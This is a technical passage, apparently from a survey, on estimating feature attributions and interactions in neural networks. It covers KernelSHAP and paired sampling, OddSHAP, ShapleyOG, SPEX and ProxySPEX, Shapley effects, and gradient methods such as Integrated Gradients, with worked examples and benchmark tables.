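KernelSHAP converges to the true Shapley values as n grows, but nobody has shown that it is unbiased for a finite sample. Covert and Lee constructed an unbiased version that estimates only b and calculates A exactly from the known sampling distribution. They compared the two versions over 250 runs on one prediction from a census income dataset. The original had almost no bias and much lower variance, so they recommend it. One reason for the lower variance is that errors in A and b partly cancel when both are estimated from the same masks. If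 the network's output is additive, the original finds the exact scores as soon as there are enough masks to determine them, while the unbiased version still has sampling error.

Interactions between inputs make the estimates less accurate. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) reports simulations in which KernelSHAP's relative error was about 10⁻¹⁴ for an additive value function but levelled off near 0.1 for one with heavy interactions. When the function was not additive, methods that fit decision trees improved more slowly at first but eventually became more accurate than KernelSHAP.

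### Pairing each subset with its complement

Covert and Lee also proposed running the network on the complement of each sampled subset, which keeps exactly the inputs the subset masks. They proved that this paired sampling lowers the variance of the unbiased version if the value function meets a certain condition, and in their experiments it helped both versions. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact when no interaction involves more than two inputs.

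The general explanation came from Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. They split the value function into two parts, where Sᶜ is the complement of S:

odd part: v_odd(S) = (v(S) − v(Sᶜ)) / 2

even part: v_even(S) = (v(S) + v(Sᶜ)) / 2

The odd part changes sign when the analyst swaps a subset for its complement, and the even part stays the same. For "never fails", the parts are:

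| Words kept | Score | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| "never" | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| "fails" | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shapley values depend only on the odd part. To see why, take a subset S that contains input i. In the formula for φ_i, v(S) has a positive coefficient, equal to the weight for adding i to the other |S| − 1 inputs. The complement does not contain i, so v(Sᶜ) has a negative coefficient, equal to minus the weight for adding i to the d − |S| inputs of Sᶜ. The two weights are

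(|S| − 1)!·(d − |S|)! / d! and (d − |S|)!·(|S| − 1)! / d!

which are the same. The formula therefore uses only the differences v(S) − v(Sᶜ), and anything that a subset and its complement have in common cancels. In the table, the low scores of the single words are entirely in the even part, so they have no effect on the Shapley values.

The even part still acts as noise in a regression on unpaired subsets. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that pairing splits the squared error into separate sums for the odd and even parts. The regression can then fit the odd part without interference from the even part.

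The function y1 at (1, 1, 1) shows the benefit of pairing each subset with its complement. Keeping only x1 gives an output of 1, and keeping x2 and x3 gives 2, so β₁ − (β₂ + β₃) = −1 in the regression. The three scores must add up to 3, so β₁ = 1. Keeping only x2 gives 0, and keeping x1 and x3 gives 1, so β₂ = 1 by the same reasoning. This leaves 1 for β₃. With the empty and full subsets, this takes six passes and gives the exact answer. A regression with the unpaired subsets {x1}, {x2}, {x3} and {x1, x2} also takes six passes, but it gives 1.4, 0.4 and 1.2.

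A drawback of pairing is that only half of the subsets are independent draws. Fumagalli and colleagues say that pairing is not guaranteed to beat unpaired sampling, although it did on every dataset they tested with 10,000 evaluations.

### OddSHAP

The additive model in KernelSHAP cannot represent interactions among three or more inputs, and some of these belong to the odd part. Fumagalli and colleagues developed OddSHAP to include the strongest of them:

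1. Draw subsets in complementary pairs and run the network on them.
2. Fit an ensemble of decision trees to the results and use it to find the largest odd interaction terms, which are Fourier coefficients for sets with an odd number of inputs.
3. Run a regression on the single inputs and these interactions, with about ten evaluations for each coefficient.
4. Calculate the Shapley values from the fitted coefficients.

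If the budget is below ten evaluations per input, the method skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the tree ensemble.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on 30 predictions from each of eight problems, with roughly 100 evaluations per input. These are the mean squared errors for five of the problems:

| Problem | Inputs | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | OddSHAP | Best other method |
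|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 14 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ (RegressionMSR) |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 16 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ (RegressionMSR) |
| Decision trees, Estate | 15 | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ (PolySHAP-3) |
| Decision trees, Cancer | 30 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ (FFD-RD) |
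| Decision trees, NHANES | 79 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ (RegressionMSR) |

LeverageSHAP is a version of KernelSHAP that draws all subset sizes equally often. RegressionMSR fits decision trees and then corrects their remaining error by sampling. PolySHAP-3 includes every interaction of up to three inputs in the regression. FFD-RD uses a fixed set of subsets and assumes that interactions among five or more inputs are zero.

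On the health dataset NHANES, the budget was 5,864 evaluations, or 74 per input. The mean squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of input orders sampled, so the method would need about 60 times as many evaluations, or about 350,000, to match OddSHAP's error.

OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight problems, but it came second on both neural networks. Its clearest wins were on the four problems with 60 or more inputs, all of which used decision trees, for which a fast exact algorithm supplies the true values. The reference values for the two networks in the table came from running all 16,384 or 65,536 subsets, but nobody can calculate the true values for an arbitrary neural network with 79 inputs. The evidence that OddSHAP works well with many inputs therefore comes from decision trees rather than neural networks.

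That difference matters for at least one competitor, FFD-RD, which was the best method on the Cancer data but did worse than permutation sampling on both neural networks. Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions among five or more inputs are mostly negligible in the tree models but remain strong in the networks.

### Errors with small budgets

In practice, analysts often use far fewer evaluations per input. In *QuadraSHAP*, Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of KernelSHAP and a permutation-based estimator on four text classifiers with 5,000 word features each. The classifiers were support vector machines, whose output is a sum of products with one factor per feature. This structure reduces the sum over subsets to a one-dimensional integral, so they could compare the estimates with the true Shapley values.

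Both estimators were limited to 1,000 samples per text. Mohammadi and colleagues divided the largest error in each text's scores by the text's largest true score. For KernelSHAP, the median ratio ranged from 10% on a dataset of emotions to 43% on one of spam messages. For the permutation-based estimator, it ranged from 16% to 84%. KernelSHAP was more accurate on 61 of the 80 texts. With errors this large, only the most influential words are likely to stand out, and the order of the others means little. However, the limit allowed one sample for every five features, so the results do not show how KernelSHAP performs with more samples.

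*Verified SHAP* (2026) presents an alternative to sampling for small neural networks on tabular data. It calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds for each Shapley value and can narrow them until they meet at the exact value. On the three largest datasets where it found exact values, KernelSHAP ran out of memory before reaching the same accuracy.

### Choosing the next subset from earlier results

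Adaptive estimators, unlike those above, use the results so far to choose which subset to run next. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) models the value function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every subset not yet run. Because Shapley values are weighted sums of the values v(S), their uncertainty can be computed directly from the model. At each step, the method runs the subset expected to reduce this uncertainty the most. Refitting the Gaussian process after every run is slow, so the method suits problems where a single evaluation takes a lot of computation, such as retraining a model.

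*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, faster version of ShaplEIG that models only the odd part of the value function, chooses subsets in complementary pairs and refits the model only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. On a problem with 101 inputs and 2,048 evaluations, these changes and some faster calculations cut the time spent outside the evaluations from 18 hours to less than a minute. Over 15 problems, ShapleyOG was between 233 and 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, with about the same accuracy on average.

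ShapleyOG also had a lower average error than OddSHAP and five other non-adaptive estimators at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. It needed up to about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner if one evaluation of the network takes 0.01 seconds, but ShapleyOG is faster if it takes 0.1 seconds or more. ShapleyOG was almost always the most accurate estimator on the image classifier ResNet18, but its average rank on a language model with 14 input words was between 2 and 3 for most budgets. Rundel and colleagues do not know which properties of a value function cause these differences between problems.

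### Shapley effects

A Shapley value describes one prediction and has a sign. For y1 with a baseline of 0, the values are 1, 1 and 1 at the input (1, 1, 1), but 1, −1 and −1 at (1, 1, −1), where the product lowers the output. Global sensitivity analysis uses the same formula to divide the variance of an output over its whole input distribution. The statistician Art Owen proposed this in 2014, according to *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), with a value function based on the variance that a subset of inputs explains:

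v(S) = Var(E[y | x_S]) / Var(y)

The resulting scores, known as Shapley effects, are never negative and add up to 1, as *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) explains. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) states that, when inputs are independent, an input's Shapley effect is its first-order index plus an equal share of the index of every interaction it takes part in.

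For y1, knowing x2 alone explains none of the variance, but knowing it in addition to x3 explains 4/7. Each of these cases occurs in half of the orders, so the Shapley effect of x2 is 2/7:

| Output and measure | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1, first-order index | 3/7 | 0 | 0 | 3/7 |
| y1, Shapley effect | 3/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 1 |
| y1, total index | 3/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 11/7 |

With independent inputs, an input's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order and total indices. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) concludes that Shapley effects are worth calculating only when these two indices are far apart or the inputs are dependent. In the weld-seam classifier of Bahr and colleagues, the indices are far apart for the tilt of the photograph (0.37 first-order and 0.69 total). Dividing each published interaction index equally among the inputs involved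 gives Shapley effects of 0.52 for tilt, 0.29 for brightness and 0.19 for rotation, without further runs of the network.

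## Finding the input combinations that matter

Shapley values divide the effect of an interaction among the inputs involved, which hides the interaction. To find which inputs act together, the analyst must compare their joint effect with their separate effects. This takes four forward passes for two inputs, but a long prompt has far too many combinations to check one by one. Methods that search long prompts therefore assume that only a few combinations matter.

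### The four-point difference

The four-point difference measures how much the effect of one input changes when another input is present. If the inputs in a set S stay visible throughout, the difference for inputs i and j is

Δ_ij(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

For "never fails", the score is 1 with both words, −1 with either word alone and 0 with neither. With no other words visible, the difference is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. It would be 0 if the two effects added up. A negative difference can mean that the inputs contain the same information. For example, if either of two sentences is enough for a score of 1, the difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

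Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026), in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, tested this difference on networks trained on known formulas. They scored each pair of inputs by its average absolute difference over 256 data points, using values from other data points as replacements. The first formula was x1·x2 + x3·x4, with 20 other inputs that had no effect. The two true pairs ranked first among all 276 pairs in every repetition, for all four types of network. The second formula was x1·x2·x3 + x4·x5·x6·x7, which contains nine true pairs. For four of the five types of network, only three of these were among the nine highest-scoring pairs. The fifth type, which multiplies its inputs using complex numbers, ranked all nine true pairs highest.

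The pairs are probably missing because of the networks, not the score. The four unsuccessful network types had typical prediction errors of 0.13 to 0.14, while the product of four inputs has a standard deviation of 0.11. So a network could ignore that product and still predict this well.

A difference for k inputs takes 2^k forward passes, and the number of combinations also grows quickly:

| Inputs | Pairs | Triples | Sets of five |
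|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 252 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 75 million |
| 512 | 130,816 | 22 million | 288 billion |

With 100 inputs, testing every pair is still manageable. Running the network on the full input, then with each input and each pair removed, takes 5,051 passes. Adding triples raises this to 166,751, and these passes measure each combination only with every other input visible.

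### Why interaction indices disagree

The context can change the result. Suppose a model needs three particular documents to answer a question, so its score is 1 with all three and 0 otherwise. The difference for any two of them is 1 if the third is visible and 0 if it is hidden. An interaction index combines the differences from all contexts into one number. The Shapley interaction index gives each context size equal weight, so each pair has an index of 1/2.

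Other indices limit the size of the combinations they score and distribute the effect of any larger interaction among the smaller ones. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give formulas for two of them, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. With a limit of two inputs, the scores for the three documents are:

| Index | Each document | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
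| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Shapley-Taylor assigns the whole three-way interaction to the pairs. Faith-Shap chooses the scores that best predict the masked outputs, using the same weights as KernelSHAP. Its negative scores for single documents partly offset its large scores for pairs. If the limit on interaction size is three, both indices give the triple a score of 1 and everything else 0. They disagree only when some interactions involve more inputs than the limit, and the analyst rarely knows beforehand how many inputs the interactions involve.

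### Locating an input's partners

Sobol' indices for single inputs do not identify which inputs interact with each other. For example, the functions x1·x2 + x3·x4 and x1·x3 + x2·x4 pair the inputs differently. If the inputs are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], every input has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1/2 in both functions, so the two sensitivity maps are identical.

Pairwise HSIC can tell them apart. Novello and colleagues measure how strongly the output depends on two mask cells together, then subtract its dependence on each cell separately:

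HSIC_i×j = HSIC((m_i, m_j), y) − HSIC(m_i, y) − HSIC(m_j, y)

This subtraction isolates the interaction only with certain kernels. With an unsuitable one, part of the separate effects remains in the result. For masks that keep each cell with probability 1/2, Novello and colleagues proved that a suitable kernel for one cell is 1 + k0, where k0 is 1/2 if two samples have the same mask value and −1/2 if they differ. The kernel for a pair is the product of the two single-cell kernels. The score then simplifies to

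HSIC_i×j = ⅛ · (average l when two samples agree on both cells or neither − average l when they agree on exactly one)

where l is the similarity of the two outputs. For "never fails", with a kernel width of σ = 1, each word has an HSIC of 0.025 and the pair has 0.066, so the interaction is the largest of the three.

The forward passes used to score single cells are enough to score all 1,176 pairs in a 7 by 7 grid. In a photograph of a puma, the pair of cells over the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the best single cell, over the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. In the three other photographs that Novello and colleagues show, the best pair scored about a third to three-fifths as much as the best single cell. They chose these photographs by hand because many images have no strong interactions. The highest of 1,176 noisy estimates can stand out by chance, so the analyst should repeat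 the calculation with new masks. The method only scores combinations of up to two cells, and larger ones need a different approach.

### Fourier coefficients of a masked model

The Fourier expansion describes interactions of every size at once. It writes the value function as a sum with one term for each set T of inputs:

v(S) = Σ_T F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|

A term is positive if S keeps an even number of the inputs in T, and its sign flips if S keeps an odd number. To calculate the coefficient F(T), the analyst multiplies the output for every possible mask by the same sign and takes the average:

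F(T) = (1/2^d) · Σ_S (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(S)

For "never fails", with the outputs in the order neither word, "never", "fails" and both, the coefficients are:

F(no words) = (0 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = −0.25

F(never) = (0 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.25

F(fails) = (0 − 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = −0.25

F(never, fails) = (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75

The last coefficient is the four-point difference, 3, divided by 4. With more inputs, a pair's coefficient is its average four-point difference over all contexts, divided by 4.

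If each word stays visible with probability 1/2, the terms are orthogonal, so the variance of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the first coefficient, which is the mean. Here the variance is 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.6875. Each word accounts for 0.0625/0.6875 = 1/11 of the variance, and the pair accounts for 9/11. These shares are the Sobol' indices of the mask values.

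The same shares show how faithful an explanation can be. Faithfulness, measured as R², is the share of the variance over random masks that the explanation predicts. The best linear model of "never fails" uses only the mean and the two single-word terms, so its R² is 2/11, or 0.18. Using the Shapley values of 0.5 as additive effects gives an R² of −0.64, which is less accurate than always predicting the mean.

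Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients to terms that add an amount when all the inputs in a set are present. Calculating such a term for five inputs means adding and subtracting 32 outputs, which magnifies small errors, whereas a Fourier coefficient is an average.

### SPEX

Calculating all the coefficients directly takes 2^d forward passes. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) needs far fewer if the coefficients are sparse (only a few are large). It uses masks designed to add many coefficients together, then works out which large coefficient is in each sum.

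The function y1 = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline value of 0, can show how this works. Its eight coefficients are 1 for the mean, −0.5 for each single input, 0.5 for the pair x2 and x3, and 0 for the rest. The analyst runs only four masks, which keep no inputs, x1 and x3, x2 and x3, or x1 and x2. The outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 1. A Fourier transform of these four numbers gives four sums, or bins, each containing two of the original coefficients. The analyst then flips x1 in every mask, hiding it where it was visible and showing it where it was hidden, and repeats the calculation:

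| Coefficients in the bin | Sum | Sum with x1 flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (1) and all three inputs (0) | 1 | 1 |
| x1 (−0.5) and the pair x2, x3 (0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| x2 (−0.5) and the pair x1, x3 (0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x3 (−0.5) and the pair x1, x2 (0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Flipping an input changes the sign of every coefficient whose set contains that input. The sum in the third bin stays the same when the analyst flips x1 or x3 and becomes 0.5 when the analyst flips x2, so the bin contains the coefficient of x2 alone. The sum in the second bin changes from 0 to 1. If that bin contained a single coefficient, flipping an input could only change the sign of the sum, so the bin must contain two large coefficients.

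The full method follows the same principle:

1. Assign each input a random string of eight binary digits. These strings define 256 masks and sort all the coefficients into 256 bins. Do this three times with different strings.
2. Run the network on each set of 256 masks, and again after flipping various groups of inputs.
3. For each bin, record whether each flip changed the sign. A change means that the flipped group contains an odd number of the inputs in the unknown set.
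4. Decode this pattern of signs to identify the set, and estimate its coefficient from the bin's values.
5. Subtract that coefficient from its bins in all three sortings. This may leave another coefficient alone in its bin, so repeat steps 3 to 5 until no new ones appear.

If 80 coefficients are large, each has about a 73% chance per sorting of being the only large one in its bin. About 2% share a bin with another large coefficient in all three sortings, and step 5 can still separate some of those.

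Flipping each input separately would take 100 flips for 100 inputs. SPEX uses 40 by choosing the groups from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code for sending messages over noisy channels. The unknown set is the message, and the many small coefficients in the same bin are the noise, which can make some signs wrong. The standard decoder finds the set if the number of inputs in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It can therefore find a pair with up to three wrong signs, but it can only find a set of five if every sign is right. To improve on this, SPEX also tries reversing the most uncertain signs.

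With 40 flips and the unflipped masks, 100 inputs require 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 forward passes. A later paper by some of the same researchers puts the requirement at about 20,000. The first figure grows slowly with text length, reaching 43,008 for texts of 974 to 1,992 words.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews and on 100 questions from each of two datasets. HotpotQA asks questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, and DROP asks questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The inputs were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two. The table gives the average R² on 10,000 new random masks per text. The last column shows the best index that scores every combination up to a chosen size, where this was feasible:

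| Task and number of inputs | SPEX | Best linear model | Best full enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |
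| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |

The perfect score for the shortest reviews is unsurprising because an 11-word text has only 2,048 possible masks. SPEX beat the linear models at every length, but the gain for long DROP passages was small. For the longest reviews, SPEX used 82 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words. Shapley values used as an additive model had an R² of −17 on these reviews.

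HotpotQA also marks the sentences needed to answer each question. The strongest interactions found by SPEX contained a higher share of these sentences than those found by any other method. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of forward passes by using a second regularity. They found that large interactions are usually hierarchical, meaning that if a combination has a large coefficient, so do many of its subsets. To measure this, they took the k combinations with the largest coefficients and removed one input at a time from each. The direct subset rate is the average share of the resulting smaller combinations that are also among those k. Across 20 examples, the rate was above 80% for both film reviews and image captions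 at every k they tried.

The rate somewhat overstates the hierarchy among true interactions because it also counts single inputs. The only proper subset of a single input is the empty set, whose coefficient is the mean output and is usually large, so a single input usually counts as a success. If half of the k sets are single inputs and all of them are full successes, a rate of only 60% among the combinations gives an overall rate of 80%. On the strictest measure, which requires every subset to be among the k largest, the share was lower and fell somewhat as k grew, but it was still evidence of a hierarchy.

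Hierarchy helps because decision trees can find such interactions efficiently. A tree divides the masks according to one input at a time, each time choosing the split that most reduces the prediction error. If "never" and "fails" have some effect of their own, a split on one of them already helps, and the next split can reveal the interaction. ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Draw masks at random, keeping each input with probability 1/2, and run the network on them.
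2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. This method builds many small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly, without running the network again.
4. Keep the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in the tests.
5. If it improves predictions on held-out masks, re-estimate these coefficients by regression.

Step 3 works from the ends of each tree towards its root. A split on "never" has one branch for texts without the word and one for texts with it. Half the sum of the two branches' coefficients for a set is the coefficient of the set itself, and half their difference is the coefficient of the set with "never" added. In the example, the branch without "never" has the outputs 0 and −1, so its coefficient for "fails" is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The other branch has −1 and 1, so its coefficient is (−1 − 1)/2 = −1. The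 coefficient of the pair is half the difference, (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on 20 film reviews and 50 DROP passages, each 256 to 512 words long; 50 HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences; and 50 captioned photographs with 60 to 85 inputs (48 image patches plus the words of the caption). For film reviews and captioned photographs, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with roughly a tenth as many forward passes. It was only about three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the photographs, because fitting the trees also takes time.

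Over all four tasks, the R² of ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% higher than that of LASSO, a linear fit that sets weak effects to zero. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of passes grew, while the linear fit stopped. Butler and colleagues also used each explanation to choose the inputs whose removal would change the output most. Removing the inputs chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen with the linear fit. With the same number of passes, SPEX beat the linear fit only on the film reviews.

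Long texts still take many passes. The tests used between 2·d·log₂(d) and 8·d·log₂(d) masks for d inputs, which is 9,216 to 36,864 masks for a 512-word text and about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 inputs.

The inputs can also be parts of the network, such as attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a text. Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of 96 attention heads in three layers of a Llama language model. After 5,000 runs, they used the estimated interactions to decide which heads to keep. The reduced models answered more history questions correctly than models reduced with the linear fit.

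ProxySPEX finds the interactions in the trees, which may differ from those in the network. To correct for this, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) introduced ProxySHAP in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. It estimates the interactions in the trees' remaining errors and adds them to those found in the trees. The paper also presents a faster way to extract interactions from deep trees. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had a lower error than ProxySPEX.

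The correction does not always help, because it adds noise. For interactions of up to k of the d inputs, the bound on its variance grows with d^(k−1) divided by the number of forward passes. Triples among 100 inputs therefore require well over 10,000 passes. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for problems with fewer than 30 inputs and otherwise use the trees alone.

### Testing the sparsity assumption

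With few enough inputs, researchers can run every possible mask and check whether a small number of interactions is enough to predict the model's outputs. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, did this for image classifiers, point-cloud classifiers and language models with up to 14 billion parameters, using nine or ten inputs per example. The average number of interactions with a noticeable effect ranged from 10 to 79 across models. The 100 strongest interactions predicted the outputs for all masks with an R² of 0.997. Interactions were about as sparse in large models as in small ones. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) ran a similar check on language models, with 20 examples per setting, and also found a few strong interactions and a large majority near zero.

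These results support sparsity, but they don't directly confirm that the Fourier coefficients are sparse, which SPEX requires. Zhang and colleagues use two kinds of term. One adds an amount if all the inputs in a set are visible, and the other does so if at least one is. Ten inputs have about 2,048 such terms but only 1,024 masks, so many different combinations of terms fit the outputs exactly, and some are much sparser than others. A single term can also correspond to many Fourier coefficients. If a model's output changes only when five passages are all visible, one term describes this, but the Fourier version has 32 coefficients of equal size. With ten passages, it has 1,024.

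Mathematical results give some reason to expect interactions to be sparse. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) lists three conditions that together make them sparse: the network has no interactions above a certain size, its average confidence rises as more inputs become visible, and it remains reasonably confident when some inputs are hidden. Zhang and colleagues use a similar condition on rising confidence and also require the average output to change smoothly. They found that most examples met both conditions, though individual phrases can violate them. For example, showing only one word of "never fails" gives a lower score than showing neither.

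Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, studied how the interaction between two inputs depends on how many other inputs are visible. They tested image, text, point-cloud and tabular networks, including BERT and several vision transformers. The average interaction was strong when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the inputs were visible, and much weaker near 50%. They attribute this to the number of possible contexts, where a context is the set of other inputs that are visible. With 100 inputs, a pair has only 98 contexts containing one other input, but more than 10^28 containing half of the others. They prove that training signals from so many contexts largely cancel, so the network learns the average interaction only weakly when about half of the inputs are visible.

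This is a problem for both SPEX and ProxySPEX, because masks that keep each input with probability 1/2 almost always leave about half of the inputs visible. A pair's Fourier coefficient therefore averages its interaction mainly over the contexts where Deng and colleagues found it weakest, so an interaction that is strong in the complete prompt may have a small coefficient. The result from Deng and colleagues also shows that pairs alone cannot describe these networks, because the four-point difference would be the same in every context if a network had only pairwise interactions.

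When the coefficients are not sparse, most of SPEX's bins contain several large ones. The signs then match no single set, so the decoder finds nothing or occasionally a wrong set. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail in this case. ProxySPEX can fail even when the coefficients are sparse. Butler and colleagues built test functions from ten random sets of five inputs, with no effects from any smaller sets, and ProxySPEX's trees performed poorly on them. No single split reduces the error in such a function, so the trees cannot tell which input to split on first.

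Large combinations are hard for both methods to detect. If an answer depends on ten particular passages, all ten are visible in only about one random mask in 1,024. Five thousand masks would contain about five such cases, too few to reliably distinguish the combination's effect from chance.

The analyst can detect many of these failures by running the network on new random masks and calculating R² for the predictions. The value of 0.48 for long DROP passages means that SPEX failed to explain about half of the variance. A low R² can result from a lack of sparsity or from too few forward passes, but if it stays low as the number of passes grows, sparsity becomes doubtful. A high R² on masks that hide half of the text gives little information about interactions that appear only when nearly all of it is visible. To check for those, the analyst can hide a few inputs at a time and compare the outputs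 with the predictions.

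## Sampling compared with gradients: what each measures and costs

The estimators described so far use only forward passes. An analyst who has the network's weights can also run backward passes, each of which gives the derivatives of one output with respect to all d inputs. For a single output, this takes much less computation than sampling. However, derivatives measure the effect of very small changes to the input, and analysts usually want to know the effect of large ones, such as covering an object or deleting a sentence.

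### Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

Saliency uses the derivative itself as the score. For an image classifier whose score for class c is S_c, the map is

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x

and takes one forward and one backward pass. For y1 = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at the input (1, 1, 1), the scores are 1, 2 and 2. In photographs, the sign of a derivative can depend on the surroundings. Brightening a white ball on a dark background makes it stand out more, but brightening a dark ball on a bright background makes it stand out less. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest this as the reason why absolute values gave them clearer maps of photographs. They also capped the highest values, because a few pixels had such large derivatives that the rest of the map could look black.

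SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, averages the saliency maps of n noisy copies of the input:

(1/n) · Σ_j M_c(x + δ_j)

Each δ_j is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. On the image classifier Inception v3, a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found that SmoothGrad's highlights fell on the object more consistently than those of saliency or Integrated Gradients. They judged this by eye, and maps that look better to people do not necessarily describe the network better.

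Integrated Gradients averages the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline input b to the input x and multiplies the average by the distance moved:

score_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α·(x − b)) dα

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) approximates the integral with 20 to 300 points on the line, each of which requires a backward pass. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. For y1, on the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the derivatives at the point (α, α, α) are 1, 2α and 2α. Each averages 1 over the path, so the three inputs have the same scores as with Shapley values.

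Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x1 is always smaller than x2, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output change of 1 to x1. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output only rises once both inputs have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

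Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all give identical maps for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance and point out that some other backpropagation-based methods lack it. A black-box method always has it because it uses only the outputs.

### Where a derivative misleads

A derivative can be zero for an input that the output depends on completely. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, although setting x to 0 would lower the output by 1. Integrated Gradients gives the correct score of 1 because half of its path from 0 to 2 lies on the slope. Class probabilities also flatten. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at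 p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. Explaining the log-odds instead avoids this particular problem.

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) calls this flattening saturation and examines whether the steep part of the path really determines the scores. The flat part can also contribute, because the output may be constant there only because the inputs' effects cancel. Suppose the derivatives there are 5 for x1 and −5 for x2, and both inputs rise by 0.5. The output stays the same, but x1's score rises by 2.5 and x2's falls by 2.5.

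Derivatives can also fluctuate sharply between inputs that are almost identical. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image a short way towards a noisy copy that looks the same to a person. The network classified every image on the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly. A simple function with this behaviour is

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differs from the line y = x by more than 0.01, but its derivative, 1 + 10·cos(1000x), ranges from −9 to 11. A gradient-based saliency score could therefore have the wrong sign. Moving x by 0.1 and dividing the change in output by 0.1 gives a slope between 0.8 and 1.2, so two forward passes are more informative here than a backward pass.

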